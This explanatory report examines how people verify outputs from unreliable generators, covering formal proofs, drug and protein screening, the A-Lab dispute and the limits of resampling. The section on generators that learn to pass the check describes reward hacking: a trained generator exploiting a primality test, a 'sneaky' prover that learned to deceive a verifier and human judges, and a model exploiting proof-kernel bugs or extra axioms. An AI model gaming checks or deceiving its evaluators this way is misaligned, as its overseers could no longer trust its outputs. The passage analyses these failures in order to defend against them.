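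Somebody who uses an unreliable generator doesn't need to know whether finding is harder than checking. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, for example. A fast factoring method would be very bad for encryption, but multiplication would still confirm the factors just as quickly. The value formula includes the cost of the check, which doesn't depend on how long the search took.

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a Sudoku has no solution. For some problems, though, both answers have certificates, and programmers can write a certifying algorithm, which returns a certificate with every answer.

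Suppose a program has to seat wedding guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the program gives the hosts a seating plan, and they can look for quarrels at each table. If it isn't, the program gives them a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. If the ring has three guests, for example, two of them must share a table. The hosts can check either answer without understanding how the program searched.

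Certificates can also show that an answer is the best possible. A bakery has 4 kg of flour and 5 hours of oven time. A cake needs 1 kg and 2 hours, and a loaf needs 2 kg and 1 hour. A program outputs a plan for two cakes and one loaf, along with the claim that no plan makes more than three items. The certificate for this claim is an instruction to add the kilograms to the hours. Every item then uses 3 units and the bakery has 9, so a fourth item is impossible. Real problems may involve thousands of products and a different weight for each resource, but the check is still simple arithmetic. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that a phone could verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

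In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula applied the same idea to programs from strangers, in a design called proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Before running the program, the recipient's computer works out from the program itself what has to be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

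Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to mathematics generally. To prove that the square of an odd number *n* = 2*k* + 1 is odd, someone has to write the square as twice a whole number plus one. Finding 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1 takes a little ingenuity, while confirming it is routine algebra. In Lean, an AI model, a plug-in or a person may find the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of it. The kernel rejects any proof with a mistaken step, so users have to trust only the kernel. Lean proofs can be too long for any person to check by reading. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in 2026 has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

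All these designs require the producer to do more work. A correct program without a proof fails the check just as a dangerous one does, so the true-pass rate may be low until generators become good at writing certificates.

### Will AI solve whatever is easy to check?

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. This "verifier's law" also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task suits training if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Under these conditions, a neural network can learn from an enormous number of attempts.

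Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. A computer can score any proposed arrangement immediately, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon scores slightly better.

The essay also covers tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and inventing a diet can take a moment while testing it would take years. But preparation can reduce the work each check requires. An answer key takes effort to write, but comparing each answer with it takes almost none. If a team spends 100 hours preparing a check and uses it on 10,000 proposals, the preparation adds an average of only 36 seconds per proposal.

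The law is plausible as a tendency, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most are easy to verify. But Wei also says that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with.

Factoring is a problem for the stronger claim that AI will solve everything that is solvable and easy to check. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that conventional computers still can't factor RSA-2048, a number of the size in everyday use. Its factors exist, and one multiplication would confirm them. If "solvable" means solvable with the computing power that AI will have, the claim can still hold, but it predicts much less. Factoring also fails Wei's fifth condition, because a number that is nearly a factor gets no partial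 credit. That makes training harder, but the check is just as useful to someone who receives a proposed factor.

### The objection that checking is not easier in general

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that people draw the wrong lesson from P and NP. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P differs from NP supports only the conclusion that checking is easier than finding for those problems.

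Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Critics replied that a user doesn't have to judge every possible program. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives a baffling one can ask for a proof, or for another program that obviously halts. Likewise, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can respond to a borderline pile by asking for a taller one. In the value formula, rejecting unclear outputs lowers the true-pass rate and keeps the false-pass rate near zero, which is usually worthwhile if the generator can easily try again.

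How easy an output is to check can depend on what the producer supplies with it, as another example from the same debate shows. Anyone can make a number with exactly two large prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has this property, but the producer knows the factors and can include them.

Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from claims about all possible inputs, especially when an adversary is involved. Secure software has to withstand every attack, so an adversary needs to hide only one flaw. A critic responded that other AI systems could search for the flaw, since a claim that a specific flaw exists is usually easy to confirm. But another participant pointed out that confirming and repairing flaws one by one never establishes that none remain.

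Wentworth and the critic also disagreed about how common such hidden failures are. The critic challenged Wentworth to produce software with a flaw that people can't recognise even when somebody points it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases if they existed. He cited juries as indirect evidence, since they are unreliable even though lawyers point out the weaknesses in each other's arguments. This evidence is weak, because juries can go wrong for many other reasons.

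Wentworth is right that nobody should assume an easy check exists just because the task is checking, but users can often create one, as the critics say, by restricting what they accept. This works best for claims about programs, numbers and proofs, where everything relevant can be written down. It helps much less with the diet, because the missing information is how people's bodies respond, and a certificate can't replace the trial needed to find that out.

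### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate proves only the statement that the checker tested, which can be surprisingly far from the intended one, even for simple statements. For example, a checker of factorings that tests only whether two numbers have the right product will accept 1 and the number being factored. It must also require both factors to be greater than 1. Even then, showing that the factors are prime takes a separate test.

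A more practical example comes from de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the proof assistant's chief architect. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a library that compresses data, in Lean. It then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and decompressing the result gives back the original. That rules out a whole class of errors that testing might miss. But the theorem, taken alone, would also hold for a compressor and a decompressor that both left the data unchanged. It doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, or the program to be fast. (The new version also passed zlib's test suite, which covers some of what the theorem leaves out.)

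The matrix result also had a gap when OpenAI released it, because the Lean proof doesn't cover the full theorem in the paper. The paper's theorem allows algorithms to divide, while the Lean version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The difference hardly matters for the exponent, because mathematicians have known since 1973 how to remove divisions in most settings. But finding it required someone to compare the paper with the statement that Lean checks, as Maier did.

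People therefore still have to read the statement, but not the proof. This saves a lot of work because the statement is usually far shorter. But if nobody can formally state what they need, as with "this essay is fair" or "this software will serve our customers well", a proof assistant has nothing suitable to check.

### Generators that learn to pass the check

Unlike the argument so far, the false-pass rate depends heavily on why a proposal is wrong, because a tester measures that rate on a particular collection of errors.

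An old test for prime numbers illustrates the problem. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power of *n* − 1 by *n* leaves a remainder of 1, and most numbers that aren't prime leave some other remainder. Of the 831 non-prime numbers from 2 to 1,000, only 341, 561 and 645 pass. A tester who drew errors at random from those 831 numbers would measure a false-pass rate of about 0.4%.

Suppose a developer trains a generator by rewarding it whenever a proposal passes. It may settle on 341, which passes even though it is composite (11 × 31). Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, and so does 2³⁴⁰, which is (2¹⁰)³⁴. The false-pass rate is now 100%, although the test is the same. If half of the generator's proposals are prime, precision falls from 99.6% to 50%.

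Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training, as Stroebl and colleagues found with programs. If a check accepts 0.1% of wrong answers and a generator makes 1,000 independent attempts at a problem that it can't solve, the probability that at least one wrong answer passes is 63%.

Freivalds' test resists both problems. Its guarantee holds for every wrong matrix, however the generator chose it, because the randomness lies in the checker's choice of *r*. If a generator makes *N* attempts and the checker repeats the test *m* times on each, the probability that any wrong product passes is at most *N*/2*ᵐ*. Doubling *N* therefore requires only one more repeat per attempt to keep this bound the same. With 40 repeats, the chance that any of a million wrong products passes is less than one in a million.

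The guarantee fails if the generator can predict *r*. If the checker always used (1, 1) in the small example, the generator could propose (11, 11) as the second row instead of (10, 12). Both rows add up to 22, so the wrong one would pass every time.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ordinary reliability, which it calls completeness, from resistance to a hostile generator, which it calls soundness. Completeness means that a helpful generator, or "prover", always produces correct solutions and the check, or "verifier", accepts them, so *p* and *t* are both 100%. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family of models, even one that tries to deceive it. This requires *f* to be zero for the worst generator in the family, whereas a test on random errors estimates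 *f* for only one source of errors.

Neither AI models nor people can meet these definitions perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues tried to approximate them. They used grade-school math problems with known answers, and alternated between training a small verifier and a larger prover. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing solutions that were correct when it was helpful and incorrect when it was sneaky. They then trained the verifier on solutions from both roles.

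Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. So a generator that learned to deceive a small AI checker also became better at deceiving people, who had played no part in its training. The helpful prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to evaluate. These experiments relied on an answer key, and it is unclear how well the method would work without one.

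Planting errors and counting how many pass therefore gives a bound only for generators whose errors resemble the planted ones. A sneaky prover is a tougher test, but its failure to fool the check is little evidence that a more capable attacker would fail too. Even with a proof assistant, rewarding a model for accepted proofs also rewards it for finding a bug in the kernel. Lean has several independent kernels, so users can run a proof through more than one. They can also use Comparator, which Maier describes as checking that a proof establishes exactly the intended statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom restriction, a generator could add an axiom that assumes what it has to prove.

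Wei's law makes the problem more pressing, because developers most like to train with the same quick, scalable checks that users would most like to rely on. A developer who has trained a generator against one check should measure the generator's errors with a different check that wasn't used in training.

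## Evidence from laboratory screening of drugs, proteins and materials

Drug companies were sorting through mostly wrong proposals long before generative AI. A screening library can hold hundreds of thousands of compounds, and nearly all of them are useless for any one disease. Chemists therefore treat a good first result as a reason to run another test, and they now do the same with molecules that AI systems design. Laboratory tests are less certain than the multiplications and formal proofs that settle mathematical claims, because many things besides a useful molecule can produce the physical effect that a test measures.

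### How chemists confirm a hit

Suppose a company wants a small molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. In the primary screen, a robot adds a different compound, usually at a single concentration, to each of many tiny wells containing the enzyme. An instrument reads a signal from each well, such as the light from a dye that glows as the enzyme works. A dim well suggests that the compound has blocked the enzyme. The screen removes most inactive compounds but produces some false hits, either by chance or for chemical reasons. The Assay Guidance Manual, a free handbook from the US National Institutes of Health, covers the follow-up tests that chemists use to remove these false hits.

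The chemists first repeat the test, ideally several times and with a fresh sample. A bubble, a pipetting error or evaporation at the edge of a plate is unlikely to affect the same compound twice, so the retest removes most one-off errors. A compound that absorbs the dye's light still passes the retest, because it dims the well every time.

Next they measure a dose-response curve by testing the compound at perhaps eight or ten concentrations. A compound that binds to a single site on the enzyme should have little effect at low concentrations, then an effect that grows over a roughly hundredfold increase in concentration and levels off. This step eliminates hits whose effect varies erratically, as well as compounds too weak to be useful. An unusually steep curve may mean the molecules are clumping together and trapping the enzyme.

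A smooth curve can still be misleading, because a compound that absorbs light absorbs more of it at higher concentrations. The chemists therefore run a second assay that relies on a different physical signal, such as surface plasmon resonance. They fix one of the two molecules to a thin metal film, let the other flow past, and detect binding from a change in how the film reflects light. There is no particular reason for a compound that only dims a dye in the first assay to look like a binder in the second.

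Counter-screens test for interference directly. Chemists keep the detection system but remove the target or replace it with an unrelated protein. If a compound still appears to work, its effect must not depend on the target. For example, some screens produce their signal with luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Testing the hits on luciferase alone shows which ones only switch off the light. Adding a little detergent breaks up clumps, so a hit whose effect disappears in detergent was probably a clumping compound.

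The chemists also need to know what was in the well. Compounds decay in storage, suppliers mislabel bottles, and a trace of metal left over from the synthesis can block an enzyme by itself. Chemists can check whether the sample matches its label with mass spectrometry, which weighs molecules, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how their atoms are connected. If a fresh, purified batch is inactive, an impurity or a breakdown product probably caused the original result.

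Baell and Holloway (2010), in *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds*, tried to catch interfering compounds before any of this work. They looked for chemical structures that kept turning up as hits in six screens against different targets, and converted them into 480 patterns that a computer can search for in a library. The search takes almost no effort, but all six screens used the same detection technology, so a structure that interfered with them may be harmless in a different kind of assay. Capuzzi, Muratov and Tropsha (2017), in *Phantom PAINS*, found that many of the patterns were based on only a few compounds, and that dozens of approved drugs match at least one. A chemist who discards every match will therefore lose some good compounds, so it makes more sense to treat a match as a reason to run the relevant counter-screen.

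### A screening campaign in numbers

Suppose 100 compounds in a library of 100,000 block the enzyme. The primary screen passes 90% of the compounds that block it and 1% of those that don't. The second assay passes 90% of the blockers it tests and 2% of the non-blockers.

| Stage | Compounds tested | Active and accepted | Inactive and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | 100,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
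| Second assay | 1,089 | 81 | 20 | 80% |

The screen leaves 11 false hits for every real one, but it cuts the number of compounds that need the second assay by 99%. If the screen costs 50 cents per compound and the second assay costs $20, the campaign costs about $72,000. Running only the second assay on the whole library would cost $2 million and leave 90 active compounds among 1,998 inactive ones. Most of the improvement comes from combining the assays, because neither is very good alone at this base rate.

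These figures depend on the two assays being independent. Suppose instead that 100 of the 999 false hits absorb light, and that the second assay also measures a light signal and accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 18 of the other 899, so 108 false hits remain alongside the 81 real ones, and precision falls from 80% to 43%.

The campaign also loses 19 active compounds, and nobody will notice because the chemists don't retest the compounds they reject. The loss is usually tolerable, since the company needs only a few good starting points. A false hit is also tolerable at this stage, because the company will just run some further tests, and many checks remain before anybody takes the drug.

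### Predictive validity

Confirmation shows that a compound does what the assay measures, but not whether it helps patients, which is the central question in Scannell and Bosley's model. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times.

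The model begins with *A* candidates that the regulator would eventually approve and *U* that it would not. Discovery (*D*), preclinical testing in cells and animals (*P*) and clinical trials (*C*) each multiply the odds:

odds after trials = *A*/*U* × *t*_D/*f*_D × *t*_P/*f*_P × *t*_C/*f*_C

The multiplication is the same as for any series of checks, but here a "right" candidate is one that would win approval. A screen might have a *t*/*f* of 90 for finding candidates that block an enzyme but only 2 for finding drugs that would win approval.

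Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000. If discovery multiplies them by 50 and preclinical testing by 20, candidates enter trials with odds of 1 to 10. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports a similar rate, with one in 10 drugs that enter trials winning approval. If discovery multiplies the odds by only 5, candidates enter trials with odds of 1 to 100, even though they have passed the same number of tests.

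A drug company may not notice for years that a screening test is of little use, because it judges each stage by the results of the next. A test in cells will look successful if it predicts results in mice, but it may contribute almost nothing if results in mice poorly predict results in patients.

Scannell and Bosley measure predictive validity as the correlation between a check's scores and the final outcome across all candidates. A correlation of 1 means the check ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means its scores are unrelated to the outcome. In the main version of the model, scores and outcomes both follow bell curves. A candidate is good if its true quality lies above one threshold, and the company selects it if its score lies above another. If the company tests more candidates, it can set a higher score threshold and still select the same number. To select ten, it can take the best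 1 in 1,000 from a library of 10,000, or the best 1 in 100,000 from a library of a million.

The table applies the model to a library in which 1% of candidates are good. Each figure is the precision of the selected group.

| Correlation with the outcome | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
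| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

If a company starts with a check that has a correlation of 0.3 and selects the best 1 in 1,000 candidates, testing ten times as many raises precision from 8% to 12%. Improving the correlation to 0.4 raises precision to 14%, almost as much as testing 100 times as many. Starting from 0.5, a 0.1 improvement has about the same effect as testing ten times as many. Scannell and Bosley found that, across much of the range they studied, changing the correlation by 0.1 has a larger effect than a tenfold change in the number of candidates tested, and can sometimes offset a hundredfold change. The number tested matters more when the check is already good and good candidates are very rare.

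A larger supply of candidates helps so little because a score reflects both a candidate's quality and everything else the test responds to. In the model, a candidate that scores *y* standard deviations above average is expected to be only *ρy* standard deviations above average in quality, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality. Moving from the best 1 in 1,000 to the best 1 in 100,000 raises the score threshold from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations. If *ρ* is 0.5, expected quality rises by about 0.6 standard deviations. If *ρ* is 0.1, it rises by only about 0.1, and the higher scores mostly reflect things other than quality. An AI system that proposed 100 times as many molecules would have the same limited effect if the molecules were no better on average.

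Extra checks don't fully make up for poor ones either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each check accepts a tenth of all candidates. One check with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome accepts one good candidate for every 14 screened. Two checks at 0.7 accept one for every 33, and three at 0.6 accept one for every 70. A second check can reduce precision if it agrees closely with the first but predicts the outcome poorly, so chemists can't validate a new assay merely by showing that it agrees with an old one.

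*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a better check could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering clinical trials, if it raised the combined correlation of everything a company does before trials from 0.5 to 0.7. The paper also gives historical examples. Around the 1930s, testing a few hundred compounds in live animals did more for the discovery of antibacterial drugs than screening about 10 million compounds against isolated targets did around 2000. In hepatitis C, researchers could not practically develop drugs that attack the virus directly until there was a reliable way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself in cultured cells.

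Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry's average predictive validity fell because companies stopped needing their good tests. A test that predicts patients' responses well soon yields good drugs, as happened with stomach acid, and companies then move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests.

Scannell and Bosley often got similar results when they repeated their calculations with other distributions, but they present the fall in validity as a hypothesis. It is hard to test because candidates that fail the early checks never reach patients, so a company can't find out how they would have done. A company would also need hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Throughput is much easier to measure, which may be why managers have paid it so much attention. Scannell and colleagues recommend that experts score each test's validity in a structured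 way, since even a rough estimate can be valuable when the stakes are this high.

A stage's pass rate doesn't measure how well the stage predicts which candidates will succeed. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, model a trial that 39% of candidates pass, whatever the trial's predictive validity. Raising that validity, measured as a correlation, from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a candidate that passes 18% more likely to be profitable, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it only 1.5% more likely. The gains shrink because only about 2% of the candidates in this example are good enough to be profitable. If 39% pass, at most about 6% of those can be profitable, even with a perfect ranking.

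### What AI hit rates measure

Published hit rates for AI-designed molecules usually measure binding. They vary with the target, what the researchers count as a hit, and how many designs they discard by computer before testing any.

The CACHE challenges test computer predictions blind. Teams choose compounds that they expect to bind to a given protein, and an independent laboratory tests them. The first challenge used a part of LRRK2, a protein implicated in Parkinson's disease, that no known molecule bound to. Li, Ackloo and colleagues (2024) report in *CACHE Challenge #1* that 23 teams chose 1,955 compounds, of which 73 bound in a surface plasmon resonance assay. The threshold was lenient, since a compound counted even if it needed a concentration of nearly 150 micromolar to occupy half the protein. The teams then proposed variants of those 73 compounds, and in the end only seven chemical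 families bound in two assays that used different signals, all of them weakly. Methods that used machine learning did about as well as exhaustive simulation.

Designed proteins have done better. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding to all five targets in a laboratory test. The company Onava made and tested 322 small proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. Of those 35, 18 bound to IL-17A, an immune signalling protein, and only one bound to TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report.

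The 10.9% is the precision of a generator combined with a computational check, not GPT-6.2's base rate. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates to test, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains. The unselected designs probably bind less often.

In a second round, the model redesigned parts of proteins that already bound to their targets. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins), 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of medical antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are much higher than 10.9%, but the model started from working proteins. OpenAI also reports a success rate of 43.7% for an internal model on a benchmark called MotifBench, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised model. MotifBench counts a design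 as successful if it meets computational criteria for structure, so the figure can't be compared with laboratory binding rates.

In the most thoroughly documented recent test, Anthropic's *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two Claude models received a 16,000-word protocol and a list of targets. The models chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two contract laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

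Before any laboratory work, the models scored their designs with programs that predict how two proteins fit together. The scores helped somewhat in choosing designs, since those ranked first bound 49% of the time, compared with 28% for all designs in the same rankings. But they were little help in predicting when every design against a target would fail. None of the 90 designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, bound, although their median score was only slightly below the median for VEGF-A, a growth factor, where 54 of 90 bound. Among the designs that did bind, the score correlated only weakly (0.16) with how tightly they bound.

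The laboratories' procedure resembles ordinary hit confirmation. Both tested each design at several concentrations, and Twist Bioscience ran counter-screens with an unrelated protein on some plates. One design against a Nipah virus protein passed Twist Bioscience's quality criteria, but Shanehsazzadeh counted it as a failure because its signal had the rectangular shape that a change in the surrounding liquid produces, the same signal appeared with the unrelated protein, and Adaptyv Bio saw no response.

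The two laboratories' initial results agreed for 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 89%. The laboratories produced the proteins by different methods, so a production fault at one would not necessarily affect the other. However, both relied mainly on surface plasmon resonance, with the design fixed in place and the target flowing past it. A design that gives a false positive in that kind of measurement could pass at both. The agreement is good evidence that the results are repeatable, but a second assay that measures a different signal would be a stronger check.

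| Test | Tested | Hits | Hit rate | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACHE challenge 1 | 1,955 compounds | 73 | 4% | Binding below 150 micromolar in one assay |
| OpenAI, new binders | 322 proteins | 35 | 11% | Detectable binding |
| Shanehsazzadeh | 1,320 proteins | 354 | 27% | Binding on the combined evidence of two laboratories |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because small molecules and proteins bind in different ways and the LRRK2 target was deliberately hard. The two protein tests shared four targets, including VEGF-A and TrkA, but Claude also designed proteins for 11 others, and the tests counted hits differently. Published hit rates vary widely even for similar proteins. *Latent-X* (2025) reports that between 10% and 64% of its small proteins bound, depending on the target, with 30 to 100 designs tested for each. Anthropic considers 10% to 15% typical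 of the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

A comparison on one target in one laboratory is more informative. Adaptyv Bio had earlier run an open competition to design proteins that bind to RBX1, which helps cells dispose of proteins, and 9 of 245 new designs bound. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound, or 23 by Adaptyv Bio's measurements alone. But Claude's reading list included the competition's results, which the entrants didn't have.

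These hit rates are already high enough to be useful to a laboratory that can test a few dozen designs. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder 97% of the time. But in practice successes cluster by target, so a laboratory that needs a binder for one particular protein can't rely on an average across many proteins. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, 90 failures in a row against MBP would be virtually impossible.

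### The checks that remain after binding

A protein that binds its target may also bind to other things, break down in the blood, have no useful effect on the target, or harm the patient. OpenAI's proteins have yet to be tested for specificity, stability, biological activity and safety, according to oaoage. Axios, citing figures from OpenAI, reports that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from choosing a target to US approval. A generator that produced perfect binders instantly would shorten only the early part of that process.

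Rentosertib has come unusually far along this route for a drug that AI helped to design. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug was tested in cells and animals, then in healthy volunteers in Phase 1 trials, which are mainly meant to find safety problems.

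*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week Phase 2a trial in 71 patients. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on a placebo. The difference is encouraging, but the groups were small, the trial's main purpose was to assess safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

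Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. If the drug fails in Phase 3, every earlier check will have accepted a wrong candidate, including the AI's choice of target, the binding tests, the animal studies and the smaller trials.

The late checks can also harm people. A failed Phase 3 trial may expose hundreds of people to side effects for no benefit, whereas a failed binding assay only wastes a plate. Early checks therefore protect patients as well as saving money, since the bad candidates they remove are never tested on people. The late checks still protect the public, because regulators require the same evidence whether a chemist or an AI system proposed the molecule. An unreliable generator therefore need not make approved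 drugs less safe.

### The A-Lab dispute

Materials research has fewer compulsory checks of this kind. A laboratory can announce a discovery once it has made a powder and identified it, so the result depends heavily on that one identification.

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from databases of materials that calculations predict to be stable. Machine-learning models trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The laboratory then identified each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the regularly spaced atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks characteristic of the material. Software compared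 this pattern with those of known and predicted materials and estimated how much of the powder was the target.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. Their main objection concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. A predicted compound may contain two similar metals that alternate like the squares of a chessboard, but in a real powder the same metals often occupy those positions at random. Both versions have the same chemical composition and share most of their diffraction peaks, but the ordered version has some additional peaks, which may be faint. Software that compares the measured pattern only with ordered structures can therefore accept a disordered powder as the target.

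Leeman and colleagues argue that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They also found poor fits between measured and calculated patterns, and they think automated analysis of this kind of data is not yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human could analyse the patterns better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics. Making a powder of roughly the intended composition, with no person choosing the recipe, is an achievement even if the atoms are disordered. But his defence does much less to support the word "novel" in the paper's title, because a check that can't distinguish a predicted compound from a known relative can't establish that the compound is new.

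The two sides were therefore partly counting different things. The same powder can be a correct proposal if the goal is to make a given composition, but a wrong one if the goal is to discover a material. The useful check is to measure the powder sensitively enough to show whether the additional peaks are there, then compare it with known disordered materials. Repeating the software's analysis would not have resolved the disagreement, because the repeat would have had the same limitation. Weighing the elements in the powder would not have helped either, since the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

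Ceder's group has since worked on the check. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe software that searches for several combinations of materials that could explain a diffraction pattern, instead of only one. When more than one combination fits, a chemist can see that the powder needs another test before anyone calls it a discovery.

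## Experiments with automatic checks

A laboratory has to choose carefully which designs to make because every test takes materials and days of work. A program that checks code or answers usually finishes in seconds, so a user can let the generator keep trying until something passes, which computer scientists call resampling. This works very well with a check that almost never accepts a wrong proposal, such as a proof checker, because the generator only has to produce one right answer. Most automatic checks are less strict, so extra tries soon stop helping.

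### The ceiling on trying again

Suppose every attempt at a task has the same probability *p* of being right. The check then accepts an attempt with probability:

*q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

If the user submits the first attempt that passes and gives up after *N* failures, the probability of submitting a right answer is:

success after *N* tries = (*tp*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a user who makes all *N* attempts and picks at random among those that pass. The first factor, *tp*/*q*, is the check's precision, which doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the probability that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 100% as *N* grows. The probability of success can therefore never exceed *tp*/*q*, however many attempts the user makes.

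The table shows the results for a check with a true-pass rate of 90% and a false-pass rate of 5%.

| Tries | Right answer, *p* = 20% | Wrong answer, *p* = 20% | Right answer, *p* = 2% | Wrong answer, *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 13% | 37% |
| 20 | 81% | 18% | 20% | 55% |
| 100 | 82% | 18% | 27% | 73% |

The ceiling is about 82% for the better generator and 27% for the worse one. After 100 tries, both nearly always produce an output that passes the check, so a user who looks only at the pass rate can't tell them apart. To raise the worse generator's ceiling to 82%, the user would have to cut the false-pass rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

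Voting among the attempts also has a limit. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small AI model, made thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%.

### Why the best number of tries is small

If every task were equally hard, each extra try would add right and wrong submissions in the same proportion. The formula therefore implies that, when wrong answers do harm, a user with free computing power should either keep trying forever or never start.

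Real tasks differ greatly in difficulty. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the same set 27% of the time. The measured success rates imply that ten tries would solve 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Switching to another model has limited benefit, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar examined the results of 175 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and found 26 issues that none of them had solved.

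Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 how this variation limits resampling. Their main experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, each with a few tests. The models wrote at least 200 programs per task. The researchers used the original tests as the check and a much fuller set, HumanEval+, to determine which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed HumanEval+.

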